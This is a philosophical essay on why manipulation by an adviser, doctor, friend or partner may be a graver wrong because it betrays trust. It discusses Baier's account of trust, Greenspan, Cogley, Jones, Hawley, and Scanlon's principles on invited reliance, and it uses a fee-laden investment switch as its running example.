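# Manipulation as Betrayal of Trust in Advisory and Intimate Relationships

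## Manipulation, trust and the roles at issue

Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or playing on a weakness, and it is distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that it is worst when it comes from someone whose role invited the victim's trust, such as an adviser, doctor, friend or partner. Trust here has the meaning the philosopher Annette Baier gave it, which is reliance on another's goodwill and not just a correct prediction of what they will do. It leaves the person who trusts open to harm that she does not expect, and if the person she trusts then wrongs her, the wrong is a betrayal.

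The law already has separate rules for people in positions of trust. Fiduciary law governs people, such as trustees, who have undertaken to use their discretion over someone else's interests for that person's benefit. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts set aside transactions that one party obtained by abusing a position of dominance or a relationship of trust. It is harder to say whether the moral line falls in the same place, and why.

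### Between persuasion and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. Honest argument has failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still guilt-trip her, describe her options selectively, or use emotional blackmail by letting her know that he will sulk or end the friendship.

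In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) gives a good example of a guilt trip. A father in a remote Nebraska town wants his grown child to visit. He points out that he raised the child for all those years, that it was not always fun, and that he may not live much longer, all of which may be true.

Selective framing can also be truthful. A surgeon may tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die of it, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Some writers deny that this is manipulation, since the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into people, but that this does not entitle him to bump his rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

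Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes a case of emotional blackmail in which an adult sulks when he does not get his way, until a friend who already knew that he was upset gives in. He does not deceive the friend, or coerce the friend in the usual sense, since the friend could put up with the sulking.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation that covers all these cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, the surgeon's choice of words may qualify, but the sulk does not, because its target can see what is going on. Defining manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief or a misplaced emotion also excludes the sulk. Defining it as pressure includes the sulk but excludes the surgeon's choice of words. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest papers on the subject, allowed any of three options: deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed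 weakness. His definition covers the cases but leaves unclear what they have in common. Noggle later answered that they all induce mistakes, since the target of pressure gives way against her own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a parent, in the middle of an argument with the other parent, calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and the children cheer. The other parent is manipulated into giving in but makes no mistake, given how disappointed the children would otherwise be. Cohen concludes that no definition will work and that people recognise manipulation by its resemblance to clear cases. Rudinow's looser definition is good enough for asking about trust, as long as one remembers that its boundaries are imprecise.

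The relationship between two people affects whether an act counts as manipulation. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be a frank reminder of a choice's consequences, manipulative pressure or an outright threat, and Cohen argues that only the context settles which. In another of his examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party where he hopes to meet a friend of hers. He tells her truthfully that she would meet useful people, and Cohen sees no manipulation in this, whatever David is hoping for. But when David knows that Dina is attracted to him and approaches her unasked with the same advice, Cohen says that he manipulates her. The first verdict seems right if David is an acquaintance, since Dina's request more or less clears him. It would be much harder to accept if he were her paid adviser and had a stake in the answer, because her request would then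 put him under an obligation.

### An adviser and a stranger

Suppose a client has $200,000 to invest for 20 years. She holds a fund that charges 0.2% a year. A man wants her to move to a fund that charges 1.2% a year and pays him a commission. Both funds return 5% a year before charges and would fall equally far in a crash.

He plays on her fear of a crash. He dwells on the worst years on record and on people who lost their savings shortly before they retired, and he asks her how she would live if it happened to her. He tells her nothing false, but he does not mention the commission or that the new fund is no safer, and she moves her money.

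After charges, her money now grows at 3.8% a year instead of 4.8%:

- cheaper fund: $200,000 × 1.048²⁰ ≈ $511,000
- dearer fund: $200,000 × 1.038²⁰ ≈ $422,000

She loses about $89,000, a little over a sixth of what she would have had.

The man is a stranger in one version of the story, and in the other he has been her adviser for ten years and told her at the start to leave it to him. The versions are otherwise identical, including the words he uses and the size of his commission. This is artificial, because in real life she would probably check what a stranger told her and might not check what her adviser did. But if the adviser's conduct still seems worse without that difference, his higher rate of success cannot be the whole reason.

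### Three explanations of the wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is has probably done the right thing. On one view, manipulation is still a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect and counts against an act even when other reasons outweigh it. The interrogator would then have had some reason to prefer an honest method, had one been available. On another view, manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and circumstances can cancel the presumption, leaving no wrong to outweigh. W. Jared Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, calls cases where the wrong is outweighed exceptions and cases where it is undercut exemptions. Trash talk on a basketball court may be exempt. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption lapses in some settings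 and that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong everywhere else. Sarah Buss and Cohen (2025) go further and argue that a good deal of manipulation is harmless. The claim about trust can be consistent with all of these views, because it concerns the manipulation that does wrong someone and how seriously it wrongs them.

It is hard to explain by harm alone why manipulation is wrong, when it is. Harm is the most obvious explanation, since manipulators mostly act for their own benefit and at the target's expense, and the client's loss of $89,000 is serious. But some manipulation helps its target. Suppose that Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and that Irving plays on her feelings to stop her. He does her good, yet it would have been better to find some other way. Harm also fails to distinguish the adviser from the stranger, since the client loses the same sum to each. Someone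 who explains the wrong by harm could add further losses, such as the client never trusting an adviser again, but she doesn't suffer that loss if she never finds out.

The next explanation appeals to autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life by her own reasons. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This fits the client, who can still choose either fund but does so while preoccupied with a crash and not thinking about the charges. One awkward case for the autonomy view is a teacher who manipulates a student into a course that gives the student more control over her life in the long run. A defender of the view has to say either that this was not wrong or that a brief loss of autonomy counts against it even though the student gains overall. The main difficulty for this section is that the fear distorts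 the client's reasoning in the same way and to the same degree whoever stirred it up.

Others say that a manipulator treats a person as a thing. Claudia Mills says he is interested in reasons as "causal levers", caring what a consideration will make the person do and not whether it is a good one. The idea comes from Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Massimo Renzo makes it more precise by arguing that the manipulator leaves his target's power to reason intact and uses it for his own ends, which is a special way of using someone. Renzo extends this to the well-meaning manipulator, who imposes an end on his target even if that end is her own happiness. This is perhaps the best of the three descriptions of what happened to the client. It fits both versions equally well, though, because the stranger and the adviser use her reasoning in the same way to earn the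 same commission.

So each of these explanations can fully account for the wrong without mentioning who the manipulator is to the victim. Sunstein, for example, defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and his objections to manipulation concern autonomy, dignity and welfare. Yet he also remarks that the distinguishing mark of manipulation is often "a justified sense of ex post betrayal". He may mean only the feeling of having been tricked. But if he means betrayal in the full sense, the victim must have trusted the manipulator beforehand, which neither his definition nor his objections require.

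### Greenspan and the terms of the relationship

Patricia Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), does give the relationship a role. She finds two approaches in the philosophical literature. One is roughly Kantian and locates the problem in violated autonomy. The other is closer to virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good and bad character, and locates the problem in violated trust. She thinks the two approaches support each other, and that manipulation usually violates trust, "more so in some relationships than others".

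Her own proposal draws on both. When manipulation is a problem, she argues, it is because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and she compares it to price-fixing. People constantly and properly let others affect how their choices look to them. A manipulator exploits this, with or without deceit, to take more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice. One of her examples is a boss who describes every unpleasant task he assigns as a favour, because he might have assigned something worse. His employees can see what he is doing but cannot say so, because the arrangement requires them to treat him as a benefactor.

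The same tactic can therefore be acceptable in one relationship and wrong in another. A teacher may feign uncritical enthusiasm for her subject to get beginners interested. A friend may cheer up someone who is depressed by steering the conversation towards what is going well. Greenspan thinks that such roles carry a limited licence to manipulate. By the same reasoning, a financial adviser might be within his role in calming a panicking client with a few cheerful charts to stop her selling at the bottom of the market. A subordinate who cannot get a hearing openly may have a different excuse, because the terms of the relationship were unfair to begin with.

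But a licence has limits, and Greenspan illustrates them with Ulysses, who ties himself to the mast to withstand the sirens. She imagines a disloyal crew that mutinies while he is tied up. Ulysses willingly gave the crew power over him for a purpose, and they could not have wronged him in this way otherwise. Similarly, the client who left it to her adviser gave him a say over her savings so that he would look after them, and he used it to earn a commission.

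Describing manipulation as a betrayal of trust also gives the victim leverage. As Greenspan points out, a manipulator may not care that he has failed to treat someone as a rational agent. But he needs at least some of her trust to continue, and she can withhold it.

This improves on the three standard explanations, but it does not show that the adviser does something worse than the stranger. The stranger also takes more than his fair share of power over the client's choice, so his terms are unfair too. Some relationships plausibly involve more trust, and so more trust to violate, but Greenspan does not try to say how much this adds to the wrong, or what makes a particular term part of a relationship. She offers a prima facie objection from the standpoint of the person manipulated, and leaves open when other considerations defeat it.

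A stronger thesis than hers needs examining, namely that manipulation by someone whose role invited the victim's trust is, other things being equal, a graver wrong than the same manipulation by a stranger. Defending it requires an account of what grounds the adviser's heightened duty. One possible ground is the bare fact that the client trusted him. But people sometimes trust those who never asked for it and would rather not have it, and it seems odd that they could impose a strict duty on someone by doing so. Other possible grounds are that he told her to leave it to him, or that he accepted a position with power over her savings. All three are present in the example, but other cases have only some of them, so who else owes the same duty depends on which ground we choose.

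It is also an open question whether the betrayal is a distinct wrong. The adviser may have both manipulated his client and betrayed her, with the betrayal a pro tanto wrong in its own right. Or he may only have manipulated her, and the ordinary bad effects of manipulation tend to be larger when the victim trusts the manipulator. If Sophie Gibert is right that manipulation is wrong only when and because it infringes some other right, it becomes more pressing to know whether the client has a right that her adviser not abuse her trust. The two readings differ most clearly if the client dies without learning what he did. Her loss is then $89,000 whichever man caused it, so anyone who still thinks the adviser's act is worse must explain why by something other than her loss.

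## What trust adds to reliance, and the power it gives

In both versions of the example, the client relied on the man's advice when she moved her money. If the adviser wronged her more seriously than the stranger did, her trust in him must have involved something besides reliance. Most philosophers who try to say what that is start from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier thought that moral philosophers had largely ignored trust, apart from trust in God, in governments and in parties to a contract, although people depend on it constantly. They doze on trains beside strangers and ask for directions in foreign cities, and even enemies trust each other not to fire on a white flag.

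### Goodwill, habit and fear

Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them, but Baier denies that he would have let them down, let alone betrayed them. They were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them.

She separates goodwill from other motives with the example of a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to go. They can count on new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits, but neither of these is trust. They trust the shopkeeper only to the extent that they also expect him to care whether his food harms them. In most real dealings, people rely on both goodwill and other motives, as when a client counts on her adviser's goodwill and also on his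 fear of losing his licence.

Goodwill need not mean kindness. *Demoralising Trust*, a more recent paper on what people expect of those they trust, gives the example of a doctor whose concern to be kind makes her reluctant to tell a patient how ill he is, though he trusts her to tell him. Goodwill also need not come from moral virtue, since parents usually look after a child because they love her and her good is part of their own.

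Baier calls the truster's exposure to unexpected ill will "accepted vulnerability", but people can accept it in this sense without choosing it. Infants trust without choosing to, and adults often realize they trusted someone only after he has hurt them. People can even trust someone who doesn't know it or doesn't want it, although Baier suggests that proper trust gives him some chance to decline.

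### What the truster hands over

People accept the exposure to harm that trust brings because they cannot look after everything they care about alone, and anyone close enough to help can also do damage. A surgeon, for example, cannot operate without being in a position to injure the patient. Baier follows John Locke in modelling trust on entrusting, and describes it as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C.

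Identifying C, the thing entrusted, helps settle what counts as a breach. A babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if she means well, because the parents left her in charge only of the child. Baier also imagines a stranger in a library who seizes her from behind, does her no harm, and explains that he wanted to teach her to be more careful. She had trusted him with her peace and safety that day, but not with her long-term security.

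These cases bear on manipulation that is meant to help. Suppose a woman confides in a friend about her marriage, and he is so sure she should leave that he plays on her fears until she does. He bears her only goodwill, so if trust were just reliance on goodwill, he would not have betrayed it. On the three-place account he may well have betrayed it, because she trusted him with knowledge of her affairs, not with running them. Baier makes the same distinction for a confidante who acts, without asking, to remove the source of her friend's worry.

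B also needs some freedom to decide how to look after C, which Baier calls discretionary power. Even a child sent to post a letter has a little of it. Baier recalls that officials in Washington sealed the mailboxes on Inauguration Day, and a parent trusts a child who finds the box sealed to bring the letter home rather than leave it on top. Postmen in Greek villages used to read Baier's postcards and tell her the news as they handed them over. They could have used what they read for blackmail, but knowing her plans also let them deliver to her new address without instructions when she moved. Surgeons and plumbers need far more discretion than postmen, because a customer would have to know the trade herself to list the permitted methods.

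Not everyone accepts that the three-place form is basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports Paul Faulkner's objection that an infant simply trusts his mother, with no task or object in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton add that hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her *for* some particular item, and they suspect that trust is similar. Baier partly concedes the point, since there are people we would not trust with anything, even though we have not considered and rejected each possible item. The three-place form suits a client and her adviser well enough, but it suits partners less well because neither could say where their trust in the other stops. This also makes it harder for a manipulative partner to claim that the matter lay outside what she had trusted him with.

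### How discretion hides manipulation

In a later set of lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes trusting as letting someone decide how best to advance one's welfare in some matter, and being willing "to delay the accounting for a while". Trust is an alternative to vigilance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a person who trusts another to drive straight home from work but then secretly follows him the whole way. It seems she no longer trusts him. But some precautions are compatible with trust. For example, a parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance without trusting the teenager any less.

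A manipulator gains time from the delay and an excuse from his discretion. In the first year, the more expensive fund costs the client about $2,000 more than the cheaper one would have. If she noticed that her savings had grown a little slowly, she could easily blame the markets. If she asked, her adviser could say he had judged the new fund more suitable for someone so worried about a crash. She had left the matter to his judgement, and honest judgements often turn out badly. The stranger has no such excuse, because she never asked him to use his judgement on her behalf.

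Baier makes the same point about surgeons and plumbers. Those who act carelessly, or deliberately against a customer's interests, may pretend that the result came from a well-meant use of discretion. If the customer believes them, she will go on trusting them, and they can harm her again. For Baier, the special danger of trust is therefore harm the truster has not yet noticed, or ill will the trusted person has disguised.

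Baier thinks a relationship that gives the trusted person wide discretion will not last unless the truster is tactful and ready to forgive mistakes, and the trusted person can put up with some unfair criticism. A manipulator can exploit the truster's tact and forgiveness. An adviser who looks wounded whenever his client asks about charges will soon teach her to stop asking, and she may think she is only being fair to him.

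Taking away an adviser's discretion is a poor remedy, because what is good for a person changes and looking after it takes judgement. A client who reduced her adviser's discretion to nothing would be safe from him but would lose most of what she hired him for. Baier imagines someone who says she can trust a man to remember her birthday because he has a standing order at his bank to send the same flowers every year. She could only be joking or bitter. A warm atmosphere is also weak evidence that all is well. Baier treats the words "Trust me!" as a danger signal, and she warns that exploitation can go unnoticed for long periods because it is "bland and friendly", mentioning firms that sweeten the exploitation of their workers with a show of family feeling.

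### Unequal power and the limits of contract

Baier uses infants to argue that ethics cannot model all trust on contracts. An infant can do nothing for himself against his parents' will, and he trusts them before he can make an agreement with anyone. Parents who knew that their child would die within ten years would owe the child just as much in the meantime. This counts against the view of some philosophers that parents' duties are part of an exchange, in which the child repays the care when the parents are old.

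Contracts suit adults who are roughly equal in power and do not know each other well, because stating what each party must do and what happens if they don't keeps the risk low. Baier calls trust in a fellow contractor a limiting case, in which people take fewer risks for the sake of lesser goods. She points out that for most of history, wives, servants and slaves had little to bargain with and did not freely choose their most important relationships. She thinks moral philosophers overlooked this partly because most of them were men who had few dealings with women as adults.

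That explanation, even if right, would not show that contract theories are wrong. Her argument about a plumber is stronger evidence against them. When she lets him into her basement, she relies on his expertise and lack of ill will. If he planted explosives there out of a private grudge, she would not complain that he had broken a contract. She would never have thought to write in a clause against it, and she could not list the methods he may use to clear the drains. A defender of contract theories might say that such terms are implied. But the defender would then be deriving the terms from a sense of what a decent plumber would do, which the contract was supposed to explain.

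Inequality also affects how much someone can do about being manipulated. Baier says we cannot judge a case of trust until we know how much power each party has within the relationship and would have outside it. A client who discovers that her adviser is manipulating her can dismiss him, but a wife with no money of her own may see clearly how her husband controls her and still have to stay.

### The expressibility test

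Baier does not think that all trust deserves protection. She proposes a test for when a trust relationship is morally decent, and develops it through the example of an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife, including daily decisions he does not follow closely. This is sensible while he believes she wants roughly what he wants for the children. He then begins to suspect that she would like to bring the daughters up to overthrow men like him. But he controls the money, and she would lose the children if he caught her. He can sensibly go on trusting her, while watching her more closely, as long as he is confident that her fear and any remaining affection for him will outweigh her wish to defy him. She can sensibly go on seeming dutiful and hide what she is doing.

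Both are being rational, but Baier thinks something in the relationship has gone rotten. If the wife realised her husband was counting on her fear, and she had normal pride, she would look for ways to use her discretion to escape his threats. If he realised she was counting on his blindness, he would start to look. Baier generalises from this that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance.

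Love, concern for a common good and professional pride pass the test, because learning that someone is counting on these motives is more likely to strengthen them. Fear, gullibility and ignorance normally fail. Good nature and generosity may pass or fail. Some people don't mind having their generosity counted on, but others mind very much once they see that it is never returned.

A reader of Baier's paper objected that she had brought contracts back in by requiring people to spell out the terms. She replied that the services can stay vague. Only each party's reliance on the other's state of mind has to survive disclosure, and contracts don't normally mention that reliance. She does see a connection with the rules that invalidate contracts made by fraud or under duress, since people generally resent others relying on their ignorance or fear, especially if those others caused it.

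### An adviser, a partner and a doctor

The adviser in the example relies on his client not knowing about his commission, or that the new fund is no safer than her old one. If she learned that he was counting on this, she would look both things up and her ignorance would end, so the relationship fails the test. But an adviser can sometimes rely on a client's ignorance and still pass. Most clients know less about tax than their advisers, and would not pay for advice otherwise. A client can know that her ignorance keeps her adviser in business and still employ him. Baier allows something similar for intelligence officers, who can rely on the public not knowing what they know without destabilising the public's trust in them.

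Suppose a man keeps his partner from taking a job abroad by reminding her, whenever it comes up, of what he gave up for her. He relies on her guilt. If she had never noticed the pattern, seeing it might turn her guilt into annoyance, and their relationship would fail the test in that respect. But if she noticed long ago and still feels guilty, her guilt has survived and there is nothing left to disclose. Baier would presumably reply that a person with normal pride would come to resent it. But some guilt ought to survive disclosure. If his partner had gambled away his savings, he could openly count on her guilt to make her repay him, and that would look more like relying on her conscience. So the test works less well for pressure than for trickery, because people can often see pressure and still give in to it.

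A skilful doctor who relies on her patient's confidence in her skill can tell him that the treatment will only work if he trusts her enough to finish it. He will probably be just as confident afterwards, so she passes the test easily. If she is incompetent, it is more accurate to say that she relies on his ignorance of her record, which would not survive disclosure. A harder case is a skilful doctor who recommends an unnecessary operation because she needs the fee. The patient's justified confidence in her skill would survive disclosure, but his belief that she is using it for his benefit would not. The result of the test therefore depends on correctly describing what the doctor relies on, and a manipulator will offer the more flattering description.

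### What the test leaves out, and when to betray

Baier's test assumes that people normally resent exploitation, and she admits that if they do not, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass. This is a serious limitation for a theory of manipulation. A manipulator may have worn down his victim's self-respect so far that she would not object even if she learned how he controls her, and the relationship would then pass the test because of the damage he had done.

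The test also covers only two people at a time. A husband and wife live among relatives, employers and courts, and what each can expect of the other depends on all of them. The test hardly applies to brief encounters either, so it is poorly suited to comparing the adviser with the stranger, with whom the client scarcely has a relationship to assess. Baier also assesses the relationship rather than the single act. An adviser who serves a client honestly for ten years and manipulates her once still seems to have betrayed her on that occasion.

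Even where the test fits, she doubts that people should always apply it. Trust is "a fragile plant" and may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. She suggests it may be wiser to apply the test only when there is already some distrust, but she calls this a very risky bet on the justice of the system of trust one lives in.

Baier holds that betraying trust may be permissible, and even praiseworthy, when the trust is corrupt. Without justice, she writes, a community held together by trust is only "a group of mutual blackmailers and exploiters". A wife whose husband relies on her fear might flatter him into letting her manage the accounts, then use them to save for her escape. She has manipulated someone who trusted her, but on Baier's view she may have done nothing wrong. Baier also says that breaking trust is no more wrong in itself than breaking silence,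 unless there is reason to think that most familiar kinds of trust are morally sound. Anyone who holds that manipulation is worse when it betrays trust should therefore restrict the claim to trust that was already decent. This restriction weakens the thesis little, because it still covers cases like that of a client who entrusts her savings to an adviser because she believes he will look after them, and who is not exploiting or threatening him.

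### The confidence trickster

Richard Holton raised a problem for the idea that trust is reliance on goodwill. A confidence trickster may rely on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. In *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, Zac Cogley illustrates this with Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge fraud that paid existing investors with new investors' money. Cogley imagines Madoff telling a woman that he has a wonderful investment and that he and his friends need only her contribution to complete the capital. Madoff is counting on her to want to help. If she refuses, he will be disappointed, but it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed.

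Holton answered that we trust people when we rely on them from the "participant stance", the attitude we take towards others as responsible agents whom we are ready to thank or resent. Pamela Hieronymi developed this by suggesting that when we trust someone, we focus on their reasons for acting. Cogley objects that this is not enough. At a crossroads with four stop signs, he relies on other drivers to let him go first if he arrived first, and he has definite beliefs about their reasons, such as avoiding accidents and fines. If one of them cut in, he would feel angry but not betrayed.

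He concludes that the missing element is entitlement. To trust someone is to believe that her goodwill and competence can be counted on because she will respond well to being counted on, and that she owes the person who trusts her this goodwill because of their relationship. Friends, partners and parents clearly owe it. Madoff knows that he is only pretending to be a friend, so he cannot believe that the woman owes him anything.

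Baier arguably has a defence that does not require entitlement. She offered reliance on goodwill only as a first approximation, and in her fuller account the truster leaves something in another's care. Madoff leaves nothing in the woman's care; he wants her to hand over her money. But this defence would not work against an impostor who lodges with a kind family and counts on them to look after him, so Cogley's point still has some force.

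On Cogley's account, a manipulator betrays trust when his victim believes he owes her goodwill and he uses that belief against her. This describes the adviser if advisers owe such goodwill. Cogley does not list the relationships in which people owe it, and he leaves open whether doctors do. He doubts that a customer can normally feel betrayed by a dry cleaner who tears her shirt, unless years of friendly talk have led her to see the relationship as more than business.

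He allows that people can trust someone who is not really their friend, but calls such trust unreasonable because the relationship is not what they believe it to be. By that standard, Madoff's clients trusted him unreasonably, since he only pretended to be their friend. But Madoff worked hard to make the pretence convincing, and the better a fraudster is at this, the less sense it makes to call his victims unreasonable. It would be better to call their trust mistaken, and to judge whether it was reasonable by the evidence they had.

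### Jones on optimism

Karen Jones's account, which Cogley takes as his starting point, keeps goodwill but describes the attitude differently. In her 1996 paper, she treats trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to the area in which we deal with her. Trust also includes the expectation that she will be moved directly and favourably by the thought that we are counting on her. Beyond general benevolence, then, we expect her to give weight to the fact that someone in particular depends on her.

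Jones's account also describes the adviser's conduct well. He knows that his client is counting on him, which on this account should be a reason to take care, but he treats it as an opportunity to sell. A stranger who frightens the client into buying may show her just as little goodwill, but she had not expected her dependence to motivate him.

Jones also explains why the client is slow to notice. Optimism affects how people interpret evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that trust "gives rise to selective interpretation, which means that one can be fooled". Othello misses signs of what Iago is doing to him that would be obvious to anyone not already on Iago's side. So a truster may fail to detect abuse even while she is still checking, because she interprets what she finds in the other person's favour.

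Cogley accepts the bias but denies that it takes an emotion to produce it, since ordinary beliefs bias people too. Psychologists have found that someone who thinks well of a person in general tends to credit him with other good qualities, which they call the halo effect. Cogley also objects that optimism is too weak for trust. His example is Elizabeth Edwards, whose husband John, an American politician, had been unfaithful. She might decide not to monitor him while he travels, hoping that he will behave but not really believing it. Cogley says she would be gambling on him rather than trusting him.

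The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, discusses "therapeutic" trust, such as giving a teenager an important task in the hope that he will become more reliable. Many people would call this trust, although the parent has no settled belief that he will manage it. Suppose a woman takes back an unfaithful partner, hopeful but unsure, and he exploits her wish to save the relationship to hide a new affair. If trust requires belief, she did not trust him, and strictly speaking he had no trust to betray. Yet it seems much more natural to say that he betrayed her. Either trust can rest more on hope than Cogley allows, or betrayal depends partly on what someone committed to doing and not only on how confident we were that he would do it.

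### Hawley on commitment

Katherine Hawley thinks that goodwill and motives are irrelevant to the difference between trust and reliance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view is that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Madoff's reliance on his intended victim to invest is therefore not trust, because she has not committed herself to investing.

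Hawley and Baier disagree about a client who thinks her adviser is selfish and that only the regulator keeps him honest. Suppose he tells her to leave her savings to him, she does, and he then manipulates her into the more expensive fund. Baier would have to say that he has disappointed her but not betrayed her trust, because she was never relying on his goodwill. On Hawley's account he has betrayed it, because he committed himself to looking after her money and she relied on him to do so. Hawley's answer is easier to accept, since the client's low opinion of him does not seem to release him from that commitment.

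Hawley's account fits less well when the manipulation breaks no obvious commitment. A colleague might promise to check a report by Friday, do so, and in the meantime flatter its author into taking over his weekend shifts. He has kept his promise, so on this account he has manipulated her without betraying her trust, unless he was also committed to dealing honestly with her. That may be right for colleagues, but it seems wrong for close friends, and there Hawley would need to find a commitment that neither friend had put into words.

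*Demoralising Trust* offers a broader version, in which we trust people to act from a commitment we ascribe to them, whether to a goal, a project, a value or another person. Trust can therefore fail without anyone having done wrong. A husband may lose his commitment to a marriage through no fault of his own, and his wife may be hurt as badly as if he had betrayed her, but have no moral complaint against him. A manipulator, by contrast, gets his way by letting the other person go on believing in a commitment that he does not have or is not honouring.

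People can make commitments informally. In one of Hawley's examples, a man regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities, and a colleague eats what is left. She relies on him, but he owes her nothing. Hawley then changes the example so that they enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring the next day, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If he brings nothing and she goes hungry, Hawley thinks she may reasonably feel betrayed, to the extent that their conversation committed him.

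## How inviting reliance creates duties

Hawley's example of the shared lunches suggests that even a casual remark can commit someone. The adviser went further when he told his client to let him handle her savings. If words like these create a duty, that would help explain why he owes her more than the stranger does. But philosophers disagree about how they create it, and some think the invitation doesn't independently contribute to the duty.

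### From an invitation to a duty

A person can invite reliance without saying anything. Courts face the question of what counts as an invitation when careless work costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property. *The Ambit of Negligence Liability for Pure Economic Loss* (Gergen, 2006) takes its answer from Stephen Perry. On Perry's test, a man undertakes to do something for a woman if he knows, or should know, that she could reasonably conclude from his conduct that he intends her to believe she may rely on him. His private intentions do not matter, so a brass plate or the job title "adviser" can be an invitation. Perry also discusses Kant's walks. Kant has no duty to keep them up merely because he knows that a citizen sets his watch by them, but he would have one if he had told the citizen to rely on him.

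The other person then has to accept the invitation. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) distinguishes understanding an invitation from accepting it. If a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he understands her but won't take her word for it, she has still told him, and she may feel slighted. She would have no reason to feel slighted if he had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post and doubted only the watch. A passer-by who overhears her and doesn't believe her does not slight her, because she wasn't speaking to him. Similarly, a client who checks every recommendation from her adviser with her accountant before acting on it has understood the adviser's invitation but not fully accepted it.

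Her reliance should also be reasonable. Hinchman's companion paper, *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), sets a standard that is fairly easy to meet. A person can reasonably trust advice without first checking the adviser's record, as long as she has some evidence that he is not acting purely from self-interest and there is no sign of untrustworthiness she should have noticed. In a community where few people could or would advise others for those others' own good, she would need positive evidence first. The client easily meets this standard after ten years of apparently decent service. It is less clear that she could reasonably trust a stranger who approached her with something to sell.

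Finally, she changes her position, meaning she acts in a way that will leave her worse off if he lets her down. *Reasonable Reliance In Estoppel By Conduct* explains that this step is required by the legal doctrine of estoppel, which can hold people to assumptions they have led others to act on. The client visibly changes her position when she moves her money, but she had already changed it years before, when she stopped reading about charges and didn't hire anyone else, which is why she doesn't notice what the move costs her.

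### MacCormick's theory of promising and Raz's reply

The simplest account derives the duty from reliance alone. In a 1972 exchange with Joseph Raz, Neil MacCormick argued that to promise is to speak about one's future conduct with the open intention of getting someone to rely on it, and that her reliance then makes it wrong to let her down. He thought that promising needs no special social convention, unlike divorcing someone by saying a formula, which works only where law or custom gives the formula that effect. His theory easily covers the adviser, even though the adviser never used the word "promise".

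One problem is that a promise seems to bind as soon as the other person accepts it, even if she never relies on it. People also encourage reliance without binding themselves, as when someone mentions that he expects to be in the library on Friday and a friend plans her day around it. Raz instead explained promising as a normative power, a power to change what one owes by communicating the intention to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, promisors on this view obligate themselves directly, not through a convention or expectations they have raised.

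Raz has the better account of promises, but MacCormick's may be more useful for manipulation. An adviser who wants the benefits of trust without its burdens will reassure his client but take care never to undertake an obligation. If he gets his client to rely on him in this way, he has a duty on MacCormick's account, whether or not he meant to accept one. Both accounts could be right about different duties.

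### Scanlon's four principles

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) derives these duties in more detail. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. He imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, one who has lost a spear on the other's side and one who has lost a boomerang. The spear's owner leads the other man to expect that he will get his boomerang back if he returns the spear. The other man throws the spear across, and its owner picks it up and walks away. The men share no convention of promising, but the spear's owner has clearly wronged the other man.

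Scanlon's principle on manipulation, as quoted in *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010), forbids getting someone to do something, without special justification, by leading her to expect a return that one has no intention of giving, when one can foresee that she will lose significantly. An adviser breaks this principle if he says "leave it to me" and never means to look after the money, but not if he meant it at the time and became greedy ten years later. His recommendation does not seem to break it either, since he frightens the client into moving her money without offering her anything in exchange. The principle therefore covers much less than the usual sense of "manipulation", and the stranger might not break it at all.

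The principle of due care requires people to be careful not to raise reasonable but false expectations about what they will do, if others are likely to lose significantly by relying on those expectations. It applies to sincere people too, so if the adviser knew at the start that commissions might tempt him, he should have told her before she stopped looking elsewhere.

Under the principle of loss prevention, someone who has deliberately or carelessly raised the expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the significant loss that the other person would otherwise suffer. He can do what she expects, warn her in time, or compensate her. Estoppel in equity similarly allows reasonable notice or compensation. When the adviser recommends the more expensive fund, he could meet this requirement by telling her about his commission and that the fund is no safer than her old one.

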